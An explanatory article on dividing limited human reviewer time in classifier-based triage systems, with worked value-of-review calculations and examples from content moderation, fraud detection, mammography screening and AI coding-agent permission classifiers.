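# Allocating limited human review in triage systems

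## How triage systems divide work between classifiers and reviewers

In a triage system, a classifier scores every item and only some items go to a human reviewer. The classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here harmful and harmless, and usually scores how likely each item is to be harmful. Organisations build such systems when far more items arrive than people could review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Reviewers will never see most of those posts, so the company has to choose which ones to send them.

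Escalation means sending an item to a reviewer instead of letting the classifier's decision stand. An organisation that runs a triage system has to decide which items to escalate, how much reviewer time to pay for, and whether spending that money on the classifier would do more good.

### The path of one item

Suppose a classifier gives a social network post a score of 0.2. If its scores are calibrated, one in five posts with that score is harmful. Somebody has to check whether the scores are calibrated, because many classifiers rank items sensibly but score them too high or too low.

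The system then compares the score with one or more thresholds, which are cut-off values that people have chosen in advance. Muric and Minton (2026) describe the usual arrangement with two thresholds in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The system releases an item automatically if its score is below the lower threshold, blocks it automatically if the score reaches the upper one, and escalates everything in between. With thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9, our post goes to a reviewer, who gives a verdict. If the verdict is binding, the platform carries it out whatever the score was.

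In Lykouris and Weng's model, the platform decides when a post arrives whether to leave it up for now and whether to add it to the review queue. Later, the platform decides which queued post a reviewer should see next. The provisional decision about whether the post stays up holds until a reviewer reverses it, so a harmful post left up keeps doing harm while it waits in the queue.

### Four settings

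In Meta's content moderation, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers (*How enforcement technology works*, 2022). Meta automatically removes posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation" (*How We Review Content*, 2020). People review the unclear posts, which Meta orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

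In card fraud, the system immediately approves or declines a payment, or sends it to a fraud investigation unit if it is doubtful. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses fraud as a motivating example for a mathematical model and has no data from a bank. In this example, as in the other settings, a company can rent more computing power in seconds, but its analysts can review only a limited number of cases a day.

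Breast screening can have an automatic release but usually has no automatic "block", because no clinic treats a woman for cancer based on a score alone. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a Spanish trial with 31,000 women in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 7, about 70 percent of the total, counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's support. Compared with having two radiologists read every examination, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026). The share of women called back for further tests also rose, by 14.8 percent in relative terms, and the new workflow failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure.

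The Swedish MASAI trial used scores more cautiously. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. A human therefore read every image, and the score determined only how many radiologists did so. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the standard European protocol, in which a consensus or arbitration step usually follows when two readers disagree or both suspect cancer, so a single radiologist's verdict is not necessarily binding.

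The newest of the four settings is the AI agent that asks permission to act. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before running many commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blocked agent looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The reviewer in this setting is the user, who is in the middle of other work and was not hired to review.

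### Two kinds of error and the rates that describe them

A triage system can release something harmful or block something harmless. Anthropic says in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may let some risky actions through and may occasionally block benign ones. Moving a single threshold trades one error for the other. If a platform raises the score at which it removes posts, it wrongly removes fewer harmless posts but leaves more harmful ones up.

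Like classifiers, reviewers can miss harmful items and flag harmless ones, so measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer recognises as harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer calls harmful. Either number alone can be misleading. For example, a reviewer who calls everything harmful has a perfect detection rate.

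Published accuracy figures often cover only the cases in which the system acted. TikTok says that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today, but that figure leaves out the harmful videos that the system missed. A high percentage can also still mean a large number of mistakes. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them automatically, according to a later Social Media Today report. If the accuracy rate was still 97.6 percent, more than two million of those automatic removals were wrong.

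Anthropic's best-known figure is also one-sided, because it compares detection rates without giving false-alarm rates. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. In ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of prompts. That may partly reflect negligence, but the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch. If only 3 percent of requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would also approve 97 percent.

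How often a reviewer's "harmful" verdicts are right depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items in a given set, as well as on her detection and false-alarm rates. Prevalence is normally much higher in the review queue than in the stream of all arrivals, so it matters which set the prevalence describes. Take a reviewer with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In a queue of 1,000 items of which 200 are harmful, she correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 40, so about four in five of her "harmful" verdicts are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are harmful, the same rates give 9 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so fewer than one in six of her "harmful" verdicts is right.

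Medical papers use slightly different terms. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The "cancer detection rate" in screening trials is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, not per 1,000 women with cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that sensitivity in the MASAI trial was 80.5 percent with the software and 73.8 percent without it, with specificity at 98.5 percent in both groups. Those figures describe the whole screening process, not the accuracy of the software or of a radiologist working with it.

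### Why one summary number is not enough

Researchers often describe a classifier by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of harmful items that score at or above it against the share of harmless items that do. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

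The AUC thus measures ordering across the whole range of scores, including stretches where nobody would ever put a threshold. Consider two invented classifiers:

| | Harmful items caught when 1% of harmless items are flagged | Harmful items caught when 20% of harmless items are flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 60% | 68% | 0.80 |
| Classifier Y | 20% | 95% | 0.89 |

Y has the higher AUC, assuming straight lines between the points, and a platform that only wants to fill a large review queue should prefer it. But a platform that removes posts automatically, and accepts wrongly removing one in a hundred harmless posts, should prefer X, because it catches three times as many harmful posts as Y at that setting.

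Real comparisons show a milder version of the problem. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for breast imaging, cites a systematic review of sixteen studies in which AI generally had higher sensitivity than radiologists but slightly lower specificity. In the reader studies, the AI also had a higher pooled AUC on digital mammograms, 0.87 against 0.81. Someone who saw only the AUCs would not know that the AI's specificity was lower.

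The AUC does not depend on calibration. Halving every score, for example, doesn't change the order of the items, so the AUC stays the same. But a post that scored 0.94 would then score 0.47, and under the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 it would go to the review queue instead of being removed automatically.

### Escalation volume, review budget and classifier quality

"More human review" may mean that a platform sends more items to reviewers or that it employs more reviewers. Escalation volume is the number of items sent to reviewers in a given period, and the review budget is the reviewer time available in that period. Both differ from classifier quality, which is how well the classifier's scores separate harmful from harmless items near the thresholds in use, and how well calibrated those scores are.

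The number of items escalated to reviewers depends on the classifier's threshold, so it can change overnight with the same staff and the same classifier. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) uses a classifier to predict whether reviewers will reject a proposed edit to the programming site. Edits at or above the threshold go to reviewers first, so lowering the threshold sends more edits to them. Thresholds for automatic removal can also change without a new classifier. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Whether this makes more work for reviewers depends on whether the company escalates the posts it no longer removes or leaves them up. Escalation volume can also change while the threshold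 stays the same, for instance when a news event brings a surge of posts.

The review budget changes when an organisation hires or dismisses reviewers. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators covering the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its update for the first half of 2026. Having fewer moderators does not change the classifier's scores, and the drop in headcount is not evidence that the classifier got better or worse.

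The same number of review hours can cover different numbers of items. Ten reviewers who each work six hours and handle 50 items an hour get through 3,000 items a day. They get through only 1,500 if the items are videos that take twice as long, or if two reviewers look at each item. Muric and Minton express the review budget as a maximum number of items, a simplification that holds only if every review takes about the same time.

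Some designs deliberately tie the volume of posts sent for review to the review budget. In a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the number of moderators and their speed determine what share of all posts in a language can be reviewed. The simulated platform reviews that share from the top of the ranking down, so the budget determines the threshold. Where an organisation sets the threshold independently, the number of posts flagged may not match the number reviewers can read. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes the message in which Facebook blamed a high volume of reports for its decision not to send some users' reports on for human review.

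Classifier quality can also change while the other two quantities stay the same. It can fall even if nobody changes the classifier, because new cases come to differ from its training data. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift, in which the same score carries a higher risk of error than before while the team of experts stays the same size. Quality can also rise. Meta claims in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, that newer systems found more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Better scores don't necessarily shorten the queue. A platform that always reviews the top 5 percent of posts will review as many as before, but more of them will be harmful.

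With the same classifier and the same amount of human effort, the error rate can still depend on how the work is divided. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose a complication of diabetes. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5 percent of the images and the algorithm on 4 percent. When the algorithm handled only some of the images and doctors used the time saved to give extra opinions on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5 percent.

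### What reviewer time buys

A review adds a person's judgement to the score and default action that the system already has for an item. If the system would take the same action whatever the reviewer said, the reviewer's time is wasted, even if the item was hard or interesting. The problem is to choose which items reviewers look at, and for how long, so that the expected loss from releasing harmful items and blocking harmless ones is as small as the available time allows. Computer scientists study a closely related problem called "learning to defer".

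Two-threshold systems send people the posts with scores in the middle of the range because review is most likely to change the decision on those posts. A post that is almost certainly harmless will almost certainly stay up whether or not someone reviews it. Muric and Minton, who assume perfect reviewers and count both errors equally, value a review at the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the calibrated score. Meta says that its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, and that many of these were trivial or clearly within the rules. Reviewing those posts changed few decisions, though the reviewers were no doubt right about most of them.

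Items in the middle of the range aren't always the best ones to review. Lykouris and Weng point out that the best choice depends on how much items of the same kind differ from each other. For example, one kind of post might always be mildly rude, so every example is borderline and a wrong decision matters little. Another kind might be harmless on average but include a few threats in coded language. The classifier's estimate for the rude posts is closer to the cut-off, but a reviewer may be more likely to find a serious mistake among the other kind.

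A review also can't change much once everyone has seen the post. A review that doesn't affect the post itself may still have some value, because platforms train their classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and the label can improve how the system handles later posts.

Sending an item to a reviewer adds information only if the reviewer's answer depends on the item. A user who approves every permission request by reflex adds none, however many requests the system sends. If reviewers' verdicts are binding and they make more mistakes than the classifier on the items they receive, sending them more of those items can make outcomes worse.

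## Calculate what one review is worth

A review is worth the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the expected loss if the classifier's decision stands minus the expected loss if a reviewer decides. This calculation initially excludes the reviewer's pay so that an organisation can compare the value of the review with what it pays the reviewer.

### Howard's value of information

Ronald Howard worked out the general method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He wanted a measure of information that reflected both the probabilities of events and what news of them was worth to someone with a decision to make. Claude Shannon's theory of communication uses only the probabilities. If someone is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news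 of either event counts as the same amount of information under Shannon's theory.

He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before the decision. The offer is worth the expected profit from hearing the answer and then choosing as well as possible, minus the expected profit from choosing without it. Because nobody knows the answer beforehand, the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one seems in advance.

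In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company does best to bid 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost raises the expected profit to 28/96, so that information is worth 1/96. Learning the rival bid instead raises it to 54/96, a gain of 27/96. The rival bid is worth much more to know, even though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can bid just below it or stay out if it is too low. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

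A review's value likewise depends on the decision it might change, not only on how uncertain the item is. Howard also pointed out that the value of clairvoyance is the most anyone should pay for a real investigation. A reviewer who never errs is the triage equivalent of the clairvoyant, so a real review is worth at most as much as a perfect one.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers designing machines to read printed characters had already faced the problem of when a machine should decline to answer. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections (characters left unclassified) and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) described a simple case in which every error has the same loss c, every rejection has a smaller loss c₀ and correct answers have no loss. What is now called Chow's rule comes from his 1970 paper, which *Optimal Strategies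 for Reject Option Classifiers* credits with the cost-based model of classification with a reject option.

With fixed costs, the rule follows from comparing the expected costs of answering and rejecting. Let q be the probability of the class that the machine ranks as most likely. If the machine answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)c. If it rejects, the cost is c₀. It should therefore reject whenever q is below 1 − c₀/c. With an error cost of 20 and a rejection cost of 2, the machine should reject any item for which q is below 90 percent. Chow showed that a rule of this form also minimizes the number of rejections for a given error rate.

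This setup makes two simplifying assumptions: all errors carry the same penalty, and rejecting an item carries a fixed penalty whatever happens to it next. The second is equivalent to assuming that each rejected item goes to a reviewer who is always right and is paid c₀ to review it. A triage system usually has to drop both assumptions.

### The five-band example

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 items a day, of which 200 are harmful, and a classifier with calibrated scores sorts them into five bands, A to E. In arbitrary units, the loss is 100 for releasing a harmful item, 20 for blocking a harmless one and 2 for each review.

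If an item is harmful with probability p, releasing it has an expected loss of 100p and blocking it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/6, so without reviewers the platform should block anything above 1/6 and release the rest. A perfect reviewer reduces the loss to zero, so her review is worth the smaller of the two expected losses.

| Band | Items a day | Share harmful | Loss per item if released | Loss per item if blocked | Decision without review | Value of a perfect review |
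|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 8 | Block | 8 |
| B | 300 | 20% | 20 | 16 | Block | 16 |
| C | 600 | 5% | 5 | 19 | Release | 5 |
| D | 2,000 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 19.64 | Release | 1.8 |
| E | 7,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 19.96 | Release | 0.2 |

A review in band A is worth only half as much as one in band B, even though band A is the most suspicious. The platform already blocks everything in A, so its only mistakes there are the less serious kind, blocking 40 harmless items out of 100 at a loss of 20 each. In band B, the probability that an item is harmful is close to 1/6, where blocking and releasing are about equally bad, so either decision leaves a large loss for a reviewer to remove.

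As p increases from zero, the value of a perfect review rises to a peak of 16.7 at p = 1/6 and then falls slowly. It exceeds the reviewer's pay of 2 for any p between 2 and 90 percent, and Band D falls just outside this range. This is Chow's rule with unequal error costs. Muric and Minton's formula, the smaller of p and 1 − p, is the same calculation with both costs set to 1.

The ranking depends heavily on the costs, which somebody has to judge. If releasing a harmful item cost 1,000 instead of 100, the platform would block anything with more than about a 2 percent chance of being harmful. A perfect review would then be worth 19 in band C, 18 in D, 16 in B and 8 in A, so reviewers would be most useful in band C, where 95 percent of items are harmless.

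### A reviewer who makes mistakes

If the reviewer's verdicts are binding and she has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, she releases 10 percent of harmful items and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. The expected loss after a review is therefore 100p × 0.1 + 20(1 − p) × 0.05 = 1 + 9p.

| Band | Loss without review | Loss with review (1 + 9p) | Value of the review | Value minus the cost of 2 |
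|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 16 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| C | 5 | 1.45 | 3.55 | 1.55 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.162 | 0.64 | −1.36 |
| E | 0.2 | 1.018 | −0.82 | −2.82 |

Only bands B and C are still worth the reviewer's time. Among the bands that the platform blocks, A has the largest relative drop in value per review, from 8 to 1.6. Of the 100 items in A, 40 are harmless, and the reviewer releases 38 of them, which prevents 760 in losses. The other 60 are harmful, and she releases 6 of those, which adds 600 in losses because the platform would have blocked all six without review. The net gain is 160, or 1.6 per review.

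The platform releases band C items by default, so here the same reviewer adds value by catching harmful ones. Of the 600 items, 30 are harmful, and she catches 27 of them, which saves 2,700. She also wrongly blocks between 28 and 29 harmless items, which loses 570. The net gain is 2,130, or 3.55 per review.

A better detection rate therefore raises the value of a review much more in band A than in band B. Going from 90 to 95 percent would nearly triple the value of a review in band A, to 4.6, while in band B the value would rise from 13.2 to 14.2.

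The value of this reviewer's work is 91p − 1 where the platform releases by default and 19 − 29p where it blocks by default. Both formulas are linear, so the average probability in a band gives the right average value, provided that the band does not straddle 1/6. Human error also narrows the range in which a review is worth more than it costs, from 2–90 percent for a perfect reviewer to 3.3–58.6 percent for this one.

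The value of a review in band E is negative, which is possible because the platform has to follow the reviewer's verdict. Howard's value of information can never be negative, because someone who hears the clairvoyant's answer is free to ignore it. If the platform has too few reviewer hours for all 900 items in B and C, these figures aren't enough to decide which items to review, since some reviews take longer than others.

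### A reviewer who sees only what the classifier saw

The calculation used the same error rates for the reviewer in every band. That is reasonable if her mistakes are mostly independent of the classifier's, perhaps because she reads the conversation around a post while the classifier reads only the post. It can be badly wrong if both judge the same evidence in the same way.

A reviewer who judged posts exactly as the classifier does, calling everything in bands A and B harmful and everything else harmless, would add no value in any band, because she would only confirm what the platform was going to do anyway. Over a whole day's items, she would recognise 120 of the 200 harmful ones and wrongly flag 280 of the 9,800 harmless ones, giving her a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.9 percent. If the platform used those averages to estimate the value of a review in band B,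 it would get about 7.5 instead of zero.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the general formula. They define the value v of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it as well as possible. The marginal value of a second signal is the value of having both, minus the value of having the first alone. Their own case is a doctor who receives advice from an AI. In triage the classifier comes first, so the order is reversed:

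value of the reviewer's judgement = v(score and judgement together) − v(score alone)

The formula doesn't include how well the reviewer performs on her own. Amin and colleagues describe an AI that summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read. The summary might help a non-expert a good deal, but it adds almost nothing for the expert. By the same reasoning, a skilled radiologist who reads an image after a skilled program may add little if neither has any other information.

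The marginal value can also be larger than the value of the signal alone. In another of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, which may not justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1 percent. The higher figure depends on the doctor and the AI using separate evidence, so that they rarely both flag the same healthy person.

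For cases in between, Amin and colleagues model a human and an AI who each average a number of clues from a common pool to estimate an unknown quantity, with the loss equal to the squared error. The overlap is the share of the second party's clues that the first already has. Suppose that the starting uncertainty is 1 and that either party alone would bring the expected loss down to 0.5. Their formulas then give the following results for adding the second party:

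| Overlap | Loss if someone combines the two correctly | Loss if someone treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

When two parties share half their clues, a second opinion loses more than half its benefit. The right-hand column shows what happens if a person sees the other party's estimate and counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. At 90 percent overlap, the result is worse than either party's estimate alone. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people make this mistake, but their own results are mathematical. The numbers here apply only to the case I specified, in which both parties are equally accurate.

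A platform may therefore get more from its reviewers by showing them information the classifier can't use, such as an account's history, than by training them to read the same post more carefully.

### Miscalibrated scores

All these values also assume calibrated scores. Suppose the classifier reports half the true probability in every band. The error would not show up in its AUC, but a platform that trusted the scores would misjudge what its reviews are worth, as the table shows for the reviewer with a 90 percent detection rate.

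| Band | True share harmful | Reported score | Value calculated from the score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.30 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| B | 20% | 0.10 | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| C | 5% | 0.025 | 1.28 | 3.55 |
| D | 1.8% | 0.009 | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.2% | 0.001 | −0.91 | −0.82 |

The platform would now think band A the best place for its reviewers, though reviews there don't cover their cost, and it would stop reviewing band C, where they do. In band B the score has fallen below 1/6, so the platform releases those items by default when it should block them. This adds 4 to the expected loss on every item it doesn't review. The actual value of a review in B rises from 13.2 to 17.2 because a review now also corrects the wrong default.

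*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can help when the classifier overstates the probability of one class and understates that of another. Recalibrating the scores against a sample of known outcomes addresses the problem more directly.

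### Language models that decide for themselves when to escalate

A language model working as an agent often has no separate score and threshold. It decides whether to go ahead or ask a person, and that choice doesn't directly show how confident it is or how it weighs a mistake against asking for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tried to measure the confidence and the weighting separately.

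The researchers gave eight models from four families four sets of cases with known answers: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, was a robustness check. The model made a prediction, then was shown it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers compared hints of different accuracy to see how sure a model had to be before it stopped escalating.

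They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent as the model's implicit threshold. Neither size nor family predicted this threshold. It was 53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, but 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 81 percent for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the threshold was above 100 percent, so the fit predicts that they would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint.

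If a correct action costs nothing, the best threshold is 1 − (cost of an escalation / cost of an error), which is Chow's rule again. Each implicit threshold therefore corresponds to a ratio of costs. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much. Neither was wrong, because the basic prompt mentioned no costs. But a company that replaced one model with the other could see its escalation volume change sharply without anyone deciding that errors had become more or less expensive.

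DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by removing the hint and finding the hint accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. This implied accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid much of the error. For example, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80 percent on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The method assumes that a model responds to its own confidence as it would to a stated accuracy, which is hard to check from its behaviour alone.

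The paper also proves that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten points acts as if its threshold were ten points lower.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75 percent. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

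| | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Costs stated and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself. That matches the result for Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

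Training helped even more. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. But it had not learned how reliable its own predictions were. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio.

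This experiment treats the recorded human decision as the correct answer, so the human is never wrong. If the person were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the expected loss from escalating at the four-to-one ratio would be 1 for the person's time plus 0.4 for errors. The best threshold would drop from 75 to 65 percent, and an agent tuned to 75 percent would escalate too often.

### When the help itself is limited

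The platform in the five-band example can block as many items as it likes, but a welfare office with 300 grants can't give one to every household above some fixed probability of need. Giving a grant to the wrong household also leaves another household without one, so the harm from a mistake depends on which household is next in line.

*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) asks whom such an office should check before it gives out any help. The office has a risk score for everyone. It can check a fixed share of people, and a check shows for certain whether someone is in need. The office then helps everyone whose need it has confirmed and uses what remains for people it hasn't checked. It aims to reach as many people in need as possible.

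According to their first theorem, the best plan has two cut-offs. Everyone above the upper one gets help without a check, and everyone below the lower one gets neither a check nor help. The office checks everyone in the band between them and helps those who turn out to be in need. The budgets for checks and help determine the cut-offs. The band must contain exactly as many people as the office can check, and there must be exactly enough help for the confirmed cases and everyone above the band. The cut-off the office would use if it couldn't check anyone always lies inside the band.

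Suppose there are 1,000 households whose probabilities of need are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the office has 300 grants and enough staff for 200 visits. Without visits, it would give grants to everyone above 0.70 and reach 255 households in need. With visits, the theorem's cut-offs are 0.65 and 0.85. The 150 households above 0.85 get grants without a visit, and about 139 of them are in need. Staff visit the 200 households between the cut-offs and give the remaining 150 grants to the 150 they find in need. In total, the office reaches about 289 households in need.

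Visiting the 200 households with the highest scores would do less well, bringing the total to about 269, because most of those visits only confirm that the household should have a grant, and few free up a grant for another household. Visiting the 200 most uncertain households, those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, would bring the total to 280.

The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose the office helps one household without a visit and visits another with a higher score. If it swapped the two, it would expect to reach just as many people in need, but the visit would be less likely to end in a grant. The office could give the grants it saved to somebody else, so the original plan can't have been the best. The households that get help without a visit must therefore all score higher than those the office visits. A further step shows that the band of scores that get a visit should sit as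 high as the supply of grants allows.

The same logic as in the five-band example sets the edges of the band. In the welfare example, one extra grant would let the office reach about 0.81 more households in need. Visiting a household with a 0.85 probability of need frees a grant with probability 0.15, so the visit is worth 0.15 × 0.81, or about 0.12 households. At 0.65, the visit finds need with probability 0.65, and the gain is then one household reached minus the 0.81 that the grant could have achieved elsewhere, so the visit is worth 0.65 × 0.19, which is also about 0.12. A visit is worth more inside the band and less outside it. The first visit would have been worth 0.21, so returns diminish as the office adds staff. How many visits the office should give up for an extra grant depends on what each costs.

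The theorem assumes that the amount of help is fixed, that the office can check fewer people than it can help, and that the shares of people it can check and help add up to less than the whole population. It also assumes that checks are always correct, that the scores are calibrated and as informative as the available data allow, and that there are some people at every level of risk.

In tests on real data, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues relaxed the assumption about scores. One test used a Colombian municipality where about a tenth of the land was contaminated and demining teams could clear a tenth. With scores from an ordinary machine-learning model, the share of cleared land that was contaminated rose from 39 to 70 percent when the teams could first check as much land as they could clear. Choosing the land to check at random, with a simpler model, raised the share only from 35 to 39 percent.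 In a test on American income data, the equivalent share rose from 65 to 80 percent with the best model.

In both tests, however, a check meant looking up the recorded answer, so it was still never wrong. The paper leaves fallible checks to later work. The assumption that checks are never wrong is the one least likely to hold for human reviewers. In the five-band example, ordinary mistakes lowered the upper limit of worthwhile review from 90 percent to 58.6 percent.

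## Divide a fixed amount of review time

A platform that knows what each review is worth still has to divide a day's reviewer hours by deciding which items to review, how long to spend on each and which reviewer should get it. These decisions all depend on the shadow price of review time, which is the loss that one more minute of review would avoid if the platform used that minute as well as possible.

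### Which items to review

If every review takes equally long, the platform should review the items in order of the value of a review, highest first, until the time runs out. With the fallible reviewer from the five-band example, the order is B, C, A, D.

| Reviews a day | Bands reviewed | Total loss avoided | Value of the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 13.2 |
| 300 | B | 3,960 | 3.55 |
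| 900 | B, C | 6,090 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | B, C, A | 6,250 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | B, C, A, D | 7,526 | −0.82 |

The last column gives the shadow price of a review slot. A platform with staff for 500 reviews a day would be partway through band C, so another slot would be worth 3.55. If a review costs 2, the platform should add reviewers until it does 900 reviews a day, because the next review would be worth only 1.6.

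The reviewers' pay matters when the platform decides how many people to hire, but not when it assigns their work. If it has already paid for 1,000 reviews, it should use the last 100 on band A, where they avoid a loss of 160, even though they wouldn't have been worth buying for 200. After 3,000 reviews, only band E is left. This reviewer's binding verdicts do more harm than good there, so the platform should give her other work.

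Some reviews take much longer than others. Suppose band B contains videos that take six minutes each to review, while every other item takes one minute. A review in band B is still worth 13.2, but that is only 2.2 a minute, compared with 3.55 in band C. With 900 minutes available, a platform that started with band B would review 150 videos and avoid a loss of 1,980. If it reviewed all 600 items in band C first and spent the other 300 minutes on 50 videos, it would avoid a loss of 2,790. The platform should therefore rank items by value per minute.

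To see why this ranking is best, suppose the platform does a review only if the loss it avoids, v, divided by the minutes it takes, t, is greater than a threshold θ. If θ is zero, the platform does every review with a positive value, which takes more time than it has. As θ rises, reviews drop off the list, starting with those worth least per minute, until the rest fit into the available time. Any other plan of the same length would replace some reviews worth more than θ per minute with reviews worth less. This value of θ is called the shadow price, and it is 2.2 a minute in the video example. Since nobody can do half a review, a few minutes may be left over at the end of the day, but the platform loses no more than the value of one review as a result.

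The cutoff θ also lets several teams divide the work without a common list. If each team reviews every item worth more than θ per minute of review, together they review the same items as a single team with one combined list. When one team is skipping reviews worth 3 a minute while another is doing reviews worth 1, moving an hour of review time from the second team's queue to the first's prevents about 120 more in losses.

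### Learning to defer

To rank items by value, the platform needs to estimate how much better a reviewer would do than the classifier on each one. A common shortcut is to ignore the reviewer's accuracy and send reviewers the items with the least certain classifications. Muric and Minton show that if reviewers never err and all errors are equally bad, this shortcut is right, and the best items to review are those with scores closest to 0.5.

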